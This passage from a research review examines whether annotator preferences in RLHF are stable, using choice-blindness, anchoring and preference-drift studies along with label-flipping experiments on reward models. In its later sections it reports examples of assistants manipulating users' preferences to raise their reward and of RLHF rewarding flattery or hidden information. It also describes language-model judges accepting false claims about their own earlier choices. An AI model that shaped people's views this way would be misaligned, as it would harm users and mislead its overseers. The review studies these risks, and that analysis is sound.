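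People who used the warm versions of the chatbot came to enjoy them less while becoming more attached to them. They also ended the month more interested in AI companionship than users of the cold versions, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for initial interest. In a separate study with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45% as both wanting and liking it more.

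Some of the growing sadness may have come from the study itself, since the rise mostly came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The decline in engagement ratings is harder to explain that way, because the researchers measured engagement after every session.

A reward model trained on first-session engagement ratings would correctly learn that people find the warm versions more engaging on average, but it would exaggerate their advantage nearly threefold compared with ratings from the twentieth session. People found the moderately warm versions most appealing and liked the warmest version less.

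Participants rated the version they had without seeing the others, so the study did not measure choices between answers. A person who has grown used to a warm chatbot might rate it 60 instead of 70 and still choose its answers over a cold chatbot's every time. Users who had come to like the cold versions more might also have chosen them over the warm ones by the end. Testing this would require showing people both kinds of answer at the beginning and end of the month.

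### Drift in simulated users

Research on personalized assistants often discusses changing preferences without measuring them in people. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, present a system that summarizes product reviews and adapts to each user's feedback. It represents a user's preferences as weights that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for durability, 0.3 for price and 0.1 for ease of use. If $w_{t,k}$ is the weight on feature $k$ in round $t$, the total drift over $T$ rounds is

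$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sum_{k} |w_{t,k} - w_{t-1,k}|$$

A user who shifts 0.2 from durability to price adds 0.4 to the total, and one who never changes has a total of zero.

This works as a definition, but it would be a poor way to measure drift in real people, because the weights have to be estimated and any error in the estimates adds to the sum. A user who always gives durability and price equal weight has no drift. But if each session's estimate of the durability weight is randomly 0.05 too high or too low, with the price weight making up the rest, the apparent drift after 20 sessions will average 1.9. By comparison, a user whose durability weight climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 has a true total of only 0.4. Anyone applying the formula to real feedback would first need to know how much the estimates vary for people whose preferences are stable.

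Roy and colleagues used simulated feedback to test how well their system adapts. In their study with people, participants preferred summaries written for a particular scenario over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. This result supports personalizing summaries, but it doesn't show whether people's priorities change from one session to the next.

By contrast, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, look for a preference that stays stable across sessions. When a user responds to an answer with a request such as "make it shorter", their method records how the model's internal activity differs between the original and revised answers. It averages these differences over the user's sessions and adds the average to the model's activity when the model answers a new question. The method depends on what they call the implicit-preference hypothesis, that individual requests vary with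 the task but a lasting preference remains after averaging.

Averaging a user's preferences across sessions hides changes over time. If someone asks for shorter answers in five sessions and longer ones in the next five, the requests may roughly cancel out, leaving the model with no length preference to follow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users' goals can change, but their test could not show how often this happens because it used 40 simulated users with fixed profiles. Each simulated user was a language model playing a person whose profile was based on a public LinkedIn page. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged which answers that person would prefer.

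The method did well in this test. With the smaller of the two models the researchers tried, the best version scored 241 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. But the simulated users were likely to have stable preferences because the researchers gave them fixed profiles. The result is evidence that the method can find a lasting preference when there is one, but we can learn little from it about whether real users have one.

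### Repeated choices between answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to measuring this with real users, by repeating 75 comparisons after three days. Participants made these choices only twice, and the study did not vary what they saw in between. The changes in their answers could be due to noise, drift or three more days of using ChatGPT.

With a third and fourth session, researchers could check whether agreement between a person's choices falls as the interval grows. If preferences drift steadily, choices made a month apart should match less well than choices made a week apart. If people are only inconsistent, the interval should make little difference. Keswani and colleagues made this comparison across several sessions of decisions about kidney patients and found signs of real change, but no AI was involved. None of the studies discussed here made it for choices between model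 answers.

Even then, researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether the model caused the drift. Suppose 32% of choices change over a month among people who don't use a particular assistant, and 37% change among people who do. A study would need about 1,400 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In practice it would need more, because comparisons by the same person are related. This is far more than 75, but a project the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues could easily collect that many. It had 2,028 participants, so ten comparisons per person at the start of the month and the same ten at the end would have produced about 20,000 repeated choices. The researchers could also have checked whether the choices moved toward the style of the chatbot each person had been using, which random inconsistency would not produce.

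## Do annotators notice when their choice is swapped?

To test how firmly people hold a preference, researchers can let them choose, present the option they rejected as the one they chose, and ask for their reasons. Many people then explain a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu tried this method on people comparing model answers, and they hardly ever objected to a swap.

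### Faces and moral opinions

The method comes from Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, and the participant had to explain the choice. Participants objected at once to 13% of the swaps. Including everyone who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%.

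Participants' explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of unswapped ones. Some explanations mentioned features found only in the face the participant was holding. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap.

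In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when their stated opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to. Participants corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot, and 69% of participants left at least one uncorrected. People with stronger opinions made more corrections, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

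### Two hundred swapped answers

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. After ten of these comparisons, a new page showed a single answer and asked the annotator to explain in writing why they had chosen it. On four of the ten pages, the answer was the one the annotator had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

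Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The annotator chose the better answer, which explained that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The annotator praised this answer as "specific and accurate", citing the part about brightness.

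Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of unreported swaps, but this treats all 200 swaps as independent, and the 18 objections came from only 11 people. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly 84% to 95%, so the low rate of objection is not due to chance. It is less clear what the low rate implies about the annotators' preferences.

### What the justifications described

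Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand:

| Justification | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the answer is not the one chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Describes the answer the annotator really chose | 69 (34.5%) |
| Describes the rejected answer on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 cases in the third row resemble the morning star example. When annotators didn't object but wrote something specific, 62% of their justifications described the original choice. One annotator praised an answer for its further details about what Columbus wanted to do, although the answer on the page had none.

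Wu takes these cases as a sign of implicit memory in people who could not consciously identify the swap. A simpler explanation is that many annotators remembered why they had chosen an answer and typed that reason without rereading the page. If so, they had a preference, could explain it, and missed the swap because they weren't looking for one.

The sorting is uncertain, since three more language models reclassified 13 of the justifications that seemed to describe the answer on the page. It would also help to know how often a justification seems to fit the rejected answer by accident, which Wu could estimate from the 300 justifications that annotators wrote without a swap.

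### Noticing without objecting

Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the annotator wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen. Calling it a bad answer did not count. Nine of the 39 people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have worked it out only when asked, but others may have noticed at the time, assumed that they or the website had made a mistake, and carried on.

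In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested for covert detection, in which people notice a swap but don't object to it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two color photographs and explained their choices aloud. Eight times, the screen showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Later, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs.

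Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who sometimes objected said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, pupils widened more when the screen showed a photograph the participant had rejected, whether or not the participant objected. This alone doesn't prove that people knew what was wrong, because pupils can react to something a person hasn't consciously identified. The memory test is stronger evidence, though some people may have correctly guessed which pairs the researchers had swapped.

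A second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly identified about 9% of the other pairs as swapped. Pooling both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps. But the gap between 83% and 29% suggests that no single figure applies to all materials. If Wu's annotators silently noticed between 29% and 83% of the swaps they didn't report, they noticed between 36% and 85% of all swaps.

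### Memory and procedure

People can miss a swap even when they took in the options well enough to recognize them later. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson, 2015), 37 students chose between pairs of faces and, about 15 minutes later, saw one face from each pair next to a similar new face. They recognized the old face 89% of the time when they had missed a swap, about as often as when there had been no swap. But when asked whether it was the face they had chosen, they were right only 44% of the time after a missed swap, compared with 78% when there had been no swap. The false feedback may have overwritten their memory of the choice, or people who already remembered their choice poorly may have been the ones who missed the swap.

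Text may be harder to remember than a face, and Wu's annotators read 40 answers. The page also showed the answer alone, so they had nothing to compare it with. Wu points out that professional annotation software often keeps both answers on the screen, so the 91% figure may not apply there.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges, telling each one that it had preferred the other answer while its original choice and reasoning were still visible. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had given only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. The models gave in much more often, typically about 91% of the time, when the prompt correctly stated their choice but urged them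 to reconsider it.

Procedure seems to matter a great deal for people too. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose between faces and type their reasons, much as Wu's annotators did. Twelve objected to at least one swap, and another twelve mentioned the swaps only when asked whether there had been any problems with the task.

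| Study | What people judged | Swaps they objected to at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Model answers, typed reasons | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards, spoken reasons | 13% |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces on a screen, typed reasons | 17% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements, spoken reasons | 41% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs on a screen, spoken reasons | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen, spoken reasons | 60% |
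| Pärnamets and colleagues | Faces on a screen, with a button for objecting | 63% |

In studies that used faces, the detection rate ranged from 13% to 63%. People's preferences about faces probably didn't differ that much between studies. The highest rate comes from the study that let participants object by clicking "I actually prefer the other face". The number of swaps also varied, from three to eight per person, and people who notice one swap start looking for others.

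Wu argues that whether annotators miss the swap or just stay silent makes no difference to training, because the label is wrong either way. But the annotators in this experiment had made their choices before Wu swapped the answers, and ordinary annotation software would have stored those choices correctly. The swaps could only corrupt labels in a system that asks annotators to confirm or revise their earlier choices and shows them the wrong ones.

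### How strong were the preferences?

Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They may have been careless or had different tastes from the original annotators, or the two answers may often have been about equally good. Wu excluded pairs with nearly identical wording, but the remaining pairs could still share most of their text. Someone who chose almost at random between two similar answers had little reason to object when the other was presented as their choice.

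Someone can firmly prefer an answer that most people reject, so low agreement with other people doesn't show that an individual's preferences are weak. Wu did not ask how confident annotators were or have them repeat any comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether they caught more swaps when they had a clear favorite. Grassi and colleagues did ask about confidence and found that people were more likely to object when they had felt sure of their choice.

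### Swaps that change later choices

Accepting a swap can change what a person chooses next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces, explained and rated some of their choices, and then chose from the same pairs again. When there had been no swap, they picked the same face 93% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original choice 57% of the time, or 44% if they had not noticed it.

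The 44% probably exaggerates the effect, because people with a weak preference are more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the next time. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem by including every swap. Seeing the rejected face for longer doesn't explain the whole effect. In a second experiment, people who looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, chose their original favorite again 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap.

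The 93% is also evidence that people who miss swaps can still have preferences. The same participants missed about two-thirds of the swaps, yet chose very consistently when their choices weren't swapped. Some of this consistency may come from remembering their first choice or having just explained it aloud.

It is less clear how long the changes last. Taya and colleagues found that swaps affected people's ratings of the faces' attractiveness later the same day, but not about two weeks later. Political attitudes may be slower to revert. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports changes that remained after about a week and were largest among people who could freely justify the false answers. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) also reports lasting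 changes.

Swaps have affected how people said they would vote. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a survey about campaign issues so that the answers favored the opposing coalition (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 millimeters toward that coalition on a 100-millimeter line, compared with 1.7 millimeters in a control group.

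In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) did not find this effect before Argentina's 2015 election. Participants also missed more than half of the swaps, but none of the 56 candidate supporters interviewed in person switched. Among the roughly 3,100 people who completed an online version, 5% changed their voting intention after swaps and 3.9% did without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants said they strongly disliked the other party, or that the survey had missed what mattered to them. They could overlook a changed answer about one policy and still know whom they wanted to vote for.

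### Training a reward model on flipped labels

To see what unreliable labels might do to training, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. One reward model had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other had 2 billion. Wu then used new pairs to measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher, and the reward margin, which is how much higher it scores that answer on average.

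The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a moderate amount of corruption. Still, the loss at 30% is about a quarter of the model's original advantage over guessing, so the phrase "virtually unchanged" in Wu's abstract is hard to justify.

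The formula behind reward models predicts this pattern. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer answer A, and a share $s$ of the labels then flip at random, the share of labels favoring A becomes

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

If 75% of annotators prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 65% of the labels still favor A. The score gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.6, but A stays ahead. For pairs ranging from an even split to a 90% majority, the formula implies that flipping 19% to 25% of labels halves the gap, which is close to what Wu found. A smaller gap may just mean that the reward model has correctly become less certain.

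Wu also tested whether flipped labels worsen the answers a system gives. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the smaller reward model picked the best, and a copy trained on unflipped labels scored the pick. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, as it had to, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The corrupted reward models still gave their own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless.

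### Why a flipped label is not an unstable preference

An annotator with no preference chooses at random, and a random choice matches the original label half the time. Flipping 16% of labels therefore does about as much damage as replacing 33% of them with random choices. By the same conversion, the larger model's margin would halve only if about two-thirds of the labels were random.

The difference matters most for close pairs. Wu found that flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margins did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest, and argues that choice blindness would be especially damaging because it mostly affects close pairs. But flipping every label in a group introduces a systematic error, whereas annotators who can't decide between two answers would get some of those labels right by luck.

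The experiment also does not show how many labels are unstable in practice. The 91% is the share of swaps that went unreported and doesn't measure how many of the original choices were wrong. Repeated judgments are a better guide. In the small retest of comparisons between ChatGPT answers, choices changed about as often as they would if people departed from their usual choice 20% of the time. That rate is within the range where Wu's margins halved, but real datasets already contain this kind of inconsistency, and Wu added the flips on top of it. The dataset's creators agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. Wu estimates that this implies 10% to 15% noise in the original labels, but if both groups were equally error-prone, each would have been wrong about 24% of the time before Wu flipped anything.

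## What is the case that the shifts reveal unformed intent?

An annotator who gives a new judgment after reading a model's critique may not have had a settled preference beforehand. On this view, people form many of their preferences while they judge, partly from the model output they read. Psychologists argued for this view long before language models were trained on human preferences.

### Different questions, different rankings

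In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes choose option A over option B but put a higher value on B. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 15% chance of winning $60, so that both pay $9 on average. Someone might choose the first bet because it is nearly safe, yet ask for at least $12 to give up the second and only $8 to give up the first. A common explanation is that people look mainly at the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

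Some annotation datasets collect scores for single answers, and others collect choices between two. Ghafouri and colleagues cite preference reversals as evidence that preferences are often constructed. They also cite a 1995 article in which Slovic argued that people don't already have a complete ranking of options to reveal. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although only the wording differs.

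Some reversals have a simpler explanation. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favored the first, while people who saw them side by side favored the second. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 5,000 jobs is a lot, so the participants may have wanted more jobs all along and lacked only a way to judge the number.

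### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely and colleagues tested whether people know what ordinary things are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. The students said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something on those terms.

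Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the top group offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as the bottom group. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If asked whether they would pay $25, they could answer either way, because $25 is within that range. If they say yes, they then price the better wine above $25 to be consistent. Someone who saw only the later answers would see orderly preferences and couldn't tell that the first answer was arbitrary.

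People's offers for wine depend partly on what they think it costs in shops, so the researchers also used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then set the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap did not close over nine rounds.

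Participants knew exactly what they were pricing, so ignorance is a poor explanation here. In a similar experiment with longer noises, participants also ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The number they had started from affected their prices but not this ranking. They seem to have known how bad the noise was without knowing how to convert that into an amount of money.

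A later experiment tested whether people know if an experience is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005), a professor read Walt Whitman's poetry to a class for about a minute and announced a 15-minute reading. Students whose social security number ended in an even digit first considered whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Those with an odd digit considered whether they would attend if they were paid that many dollars. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. Of the students who first thought about paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who first thought about being paid.

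### What survives the replications

Later experiments found much weaker effects of random numbers on prices. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) had 316 people roll a die to produce a price for a bottle of wine and then state the lowest price at which they would sell it. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original experiment had just 11 students in each fifth.

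The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List also tried to replicate the 2003 results and, according to the Nottingham School of Economics, found a more modest effect. Their high-anchor group set prices 29% above the low-anchor group's, compared with 50% in the original noise experiment. In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that this result was consistent with the original and that the economists misread it as a failure to replicate.

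Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that classic anchoring tasks replicate well, while studies of preferences have given inconsistent results. Ioannidis and colleagues offer an explanation. They reviewed 19 studies and found no effect when participants could clearly see that the anchor was random, although only two papers met that condition. Anchors that participants might have taken as informative did have an effect, especially on how they valued unfamiliar goods. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis of judgments of many kinds, found a large effect overall but weaker or no effects from random numbers.

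Some of the original students may therefore have taken their digits as a hint about the price. A model's suggested label is also a hint, so the failed replications give little reason to doubt that it influences annotators. But they weaken the argument that people who are influenced have unformed preferences, because someone with a real but uncertain preference would also take a hint.

The poetry experiment is harder to explain this way. The size of the digit made no difference, as expected from the later studies, but the kind of question made a large difference. Still, the result comes from only 81 students in one class.

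The stable rankings of wines and keyboards count against the idea that preferences are generally unformed, especially since annotators in RLHF mostly give rankings. However, the descriptions made it obvious which wine was better, whereas an annotator often has to weigh one merit against another, such as when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder.

### The argument and its weakest step

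The case for unformed intent can be put in four steps:

1. If someone already prefers one answer to another, equivalent ways of asking should usually recover that preference.
2. On unfamiliar or value-laden items, they often don't.
3. People also develop standards by looking at outputs, and often defend the resulting judgment as their own.
4. On such items, then, people had no complete preference to report before they saw the outputs.

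The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed gives the third step some support. The fact that people defend a judgment adds little, because people in choice blindness experiments also defend choices they never made.

The last step is the weakest, because a preference may exist even if a particular method doesn't recover it. In one choice blindness experiment, participants missed most of the swaps but still chose very consistently between faces that hadn't been swapped.

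A defender of the argument can reply that a hidden preference has to show up somewhere in what a person does. If a person's scores, choices and prices all disagree, and practice doesn't make them agree, then calling one of them the true preference explains nothing. The noise experiment comes closest to this, since the gap persisted through nine rounds with real money. But its participants may have been repeating their own earlier prices. In the similar experiment with longer noises, the starting number did not change how people ranked the noise among other annoyances. None of the annotation studies discussed so far checked whether the same people's scores and choices converge with practice.

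The conclusion is easier to defend because it concerns *complete* preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can measure and train on. Calling this preference unformed means only that the context determines which answer the annotator gives each time.

### No view, no ranking or no details

Intent can be unformed to different degrees. Someone who has to score a routine reply to "Hello" may have no view at all. In other cases, people have firm values that don't rank the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have what philosophers call a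 preferential gap, in which neither option seems better but the two don't seem equally good either.

Small improvements affect a gap and a tie differently. If two job offers are tied, an extra $100 a year for one of them should be enough to make a person choose it. For the person deciding whether to emigrate, an extra $100 would probably change nothing. The formula behind reward models can't express this difference. When annotators split evenly, it gives the two answers equal scores, so any improvement that raises one score should make that answer the favorite.

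Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in stages. People first evaluate the options by several separate standards, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and finally choose. An annotator may therefore know that answer A is more accurate and answer B is kinder, but have no settled view of how much each quality matters. A critique that focuses on accuracy could change which answer the annotator chooses without changing either evaluation.

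A person may also have a clear goal but never have considered the details. For example, the director of a tutoring charity might ask an AI system for a report on whether to expand into a neighboring county. The director wants to help more children without harming the existing program. The first draft compares the counties by cost per child and mentions in passing that tutors in the neighboring county often quit. The director realizes that this turnover matters more than the cost and asks for a new draft about how to keep tutors.

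Suppose the first draft had focused on test scores. The director might have asked which subjects improve most, never thought about tutors quitting, and been just as happy with the final report. If so, there was no fact beforehand about which of the two reports the director wanted, although the director would always have rejected one with invented figures. One could object that the director always cared about keeping tutors, and the draft about test scores merely failed to bring this out. Neither this example nor the general argument can rule that out.

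### Which judgment should count?

If intent is unformed, better evaluators won't be enough. Experts, closer attention and more labels per item would give developers a more precise measure of what people say under one procedure, but another procedure could produce a different and equally precise result. Wu suggests, among other remedies, that annotators state their criteria before committing to a judgment. On this reading, stating them would partly create the preference.

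Someone then has to decide whether to follow the judgment made before exposure or the one made after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might even soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

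Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases by extending the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. Normally, a system in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$ that leads to state $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed reward function $R$ scores the step. They add the person's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. If the person's current state at each step determines the score for that step, the system's total over $H$ steps is

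$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them and scores the experience −100. Seeing them turns Bob into a believer, who scores each later showing at 100. Over $H$ steps, always showing the theories scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$ in total. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, showing them is better whenever $H$ is at least three, so a system that plans that far ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would want the system never to show the theories, even though the later Bob would want it to show them always. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to every reward function that Bob could come to have.

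They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find a problem with each:

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards winning over the final judge by any means |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
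| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at each step, without planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version's, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
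| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's: all must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the "final" rule, because annotators compare answers after reading them. This training can reward a model for flattering annotators or hiding information from them.

Relying on people's judgments from before exposure can also serve them badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate living as one. An assistant that follows this "initial" rule would encourage him to become a poet and stay one.

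The mathematics alone isn't enough to decide whom to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the system had introduced Bob to opera, which he disliked at first and came to love, many people would call it education.

Their model is a better fit for people whose preferences change than for people who started with none, because it gives each version of Bob a complete reward function. The charity director started with no view on how a report about keeping tutors compares with one about test scores, so the "initial" rule would give no answer.

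### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people across many areas of life. They accept that when someone's preference changes because they learned something, a system could aim for what that person would want if they were better informed. But this doesn't work when people's values change, or when they adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one.

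Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants should meet standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. When a user's values don't rank the options, a good assistant would help the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would also leave room for the user's values to develop, without manipulating them. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Developers usually ask annotators how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than what they would personally like as users, so the comparisons are evidence about a standard.

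Before writing a full draft, an assistant of this kind might have asked the charity director whether the report should focus on cost, test scores or keeping tutors. Those options would still influence the director, but probably less than a finished report focused on one of them.

The proposal doesn't entirely avoid the original problem, because people may also form their ideas of what a good assistant does while they watch assistants work. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study were revising standards, though very specific ones. General standards may be more settled. Even without knowing what the report should be about, the director could have said that a researcher shouldn't invent figures or hide a serious drawback.

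## What is the case that the shifts are only noise and bias?

The director of the tutoring charity may have cared about keeping tutors all along, and the first draft may only have brought the issue to mind. The same could be true of annotators. On this reading they already hold preferences, called latent preferences, but their answers report them badly. Part of the error is random, and part is a pull toward whatever was on the screen. A simple formula combines the two:

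$$\text{answer} = (1-w) \times \text{latent preference} + w \times \text{suggestion} + \text{error}$$

The weight $w$ is 0 for someone who ignores the suggestion and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The error averages out to zero over many answers.

Suppose an annotator's latent view is that a text scores 40 out of 100 for harmfulness, and a model suggests 80. If $w$ is 0.4, the annotator's average answer is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56. Suppose also that any score above 50 counts as "harmful", and that the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The annotator would label the text harmful about 16% of the time when working alone and 73% of the time with the suggestion. A majority vote of five such annotators would label it harmful 3% of the time without the suggestion and 87% of the time with it.

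Nobody in this example has changed their mind about the text. The suggestion's moderate influence was enough to change the labels because the latent score was close to the cutoff, and the vote then magnified the effect. Without the suggestion, the labels would go back to what they were.

The formula also fits the finding by Ariely and colleagues that arbitrary numbers changed how much students would pay for products but not how they ranked them. If a second text has a latent score of 60 and the model's suggested score is again 80, the average answer is 68, still above the first text's 56. But if the suggested score for the second text is 20, the average answer is 44 and the ranking reverses.

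### How strong is the pull?

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, fitted a version of this formula to the judgments of 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The best-fitting weights were 0.55 for the person's own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight on advice was 0.65 when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from either a personal AI or a human expert, so human advice can also strongly influence people's estimates.

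The measured weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence on the pathologists. Suppose a pathologist who would usually answer 60 happens to answer 50 the first time. The AI estimates 60, and the pathologist ignores it and answers 60 the second time. This looks like complete adoption of the AI's estimate. When an AI is often roughly right, its estimates help predict a person's second answer even if the person never looks at them. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so they couldn't measure how much of the weight arises this way.

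A large $w$ is also not necessarily a mistake. If a person's errors and a model's errors are independent, the most accurate mixture gives the suggestion a weight of

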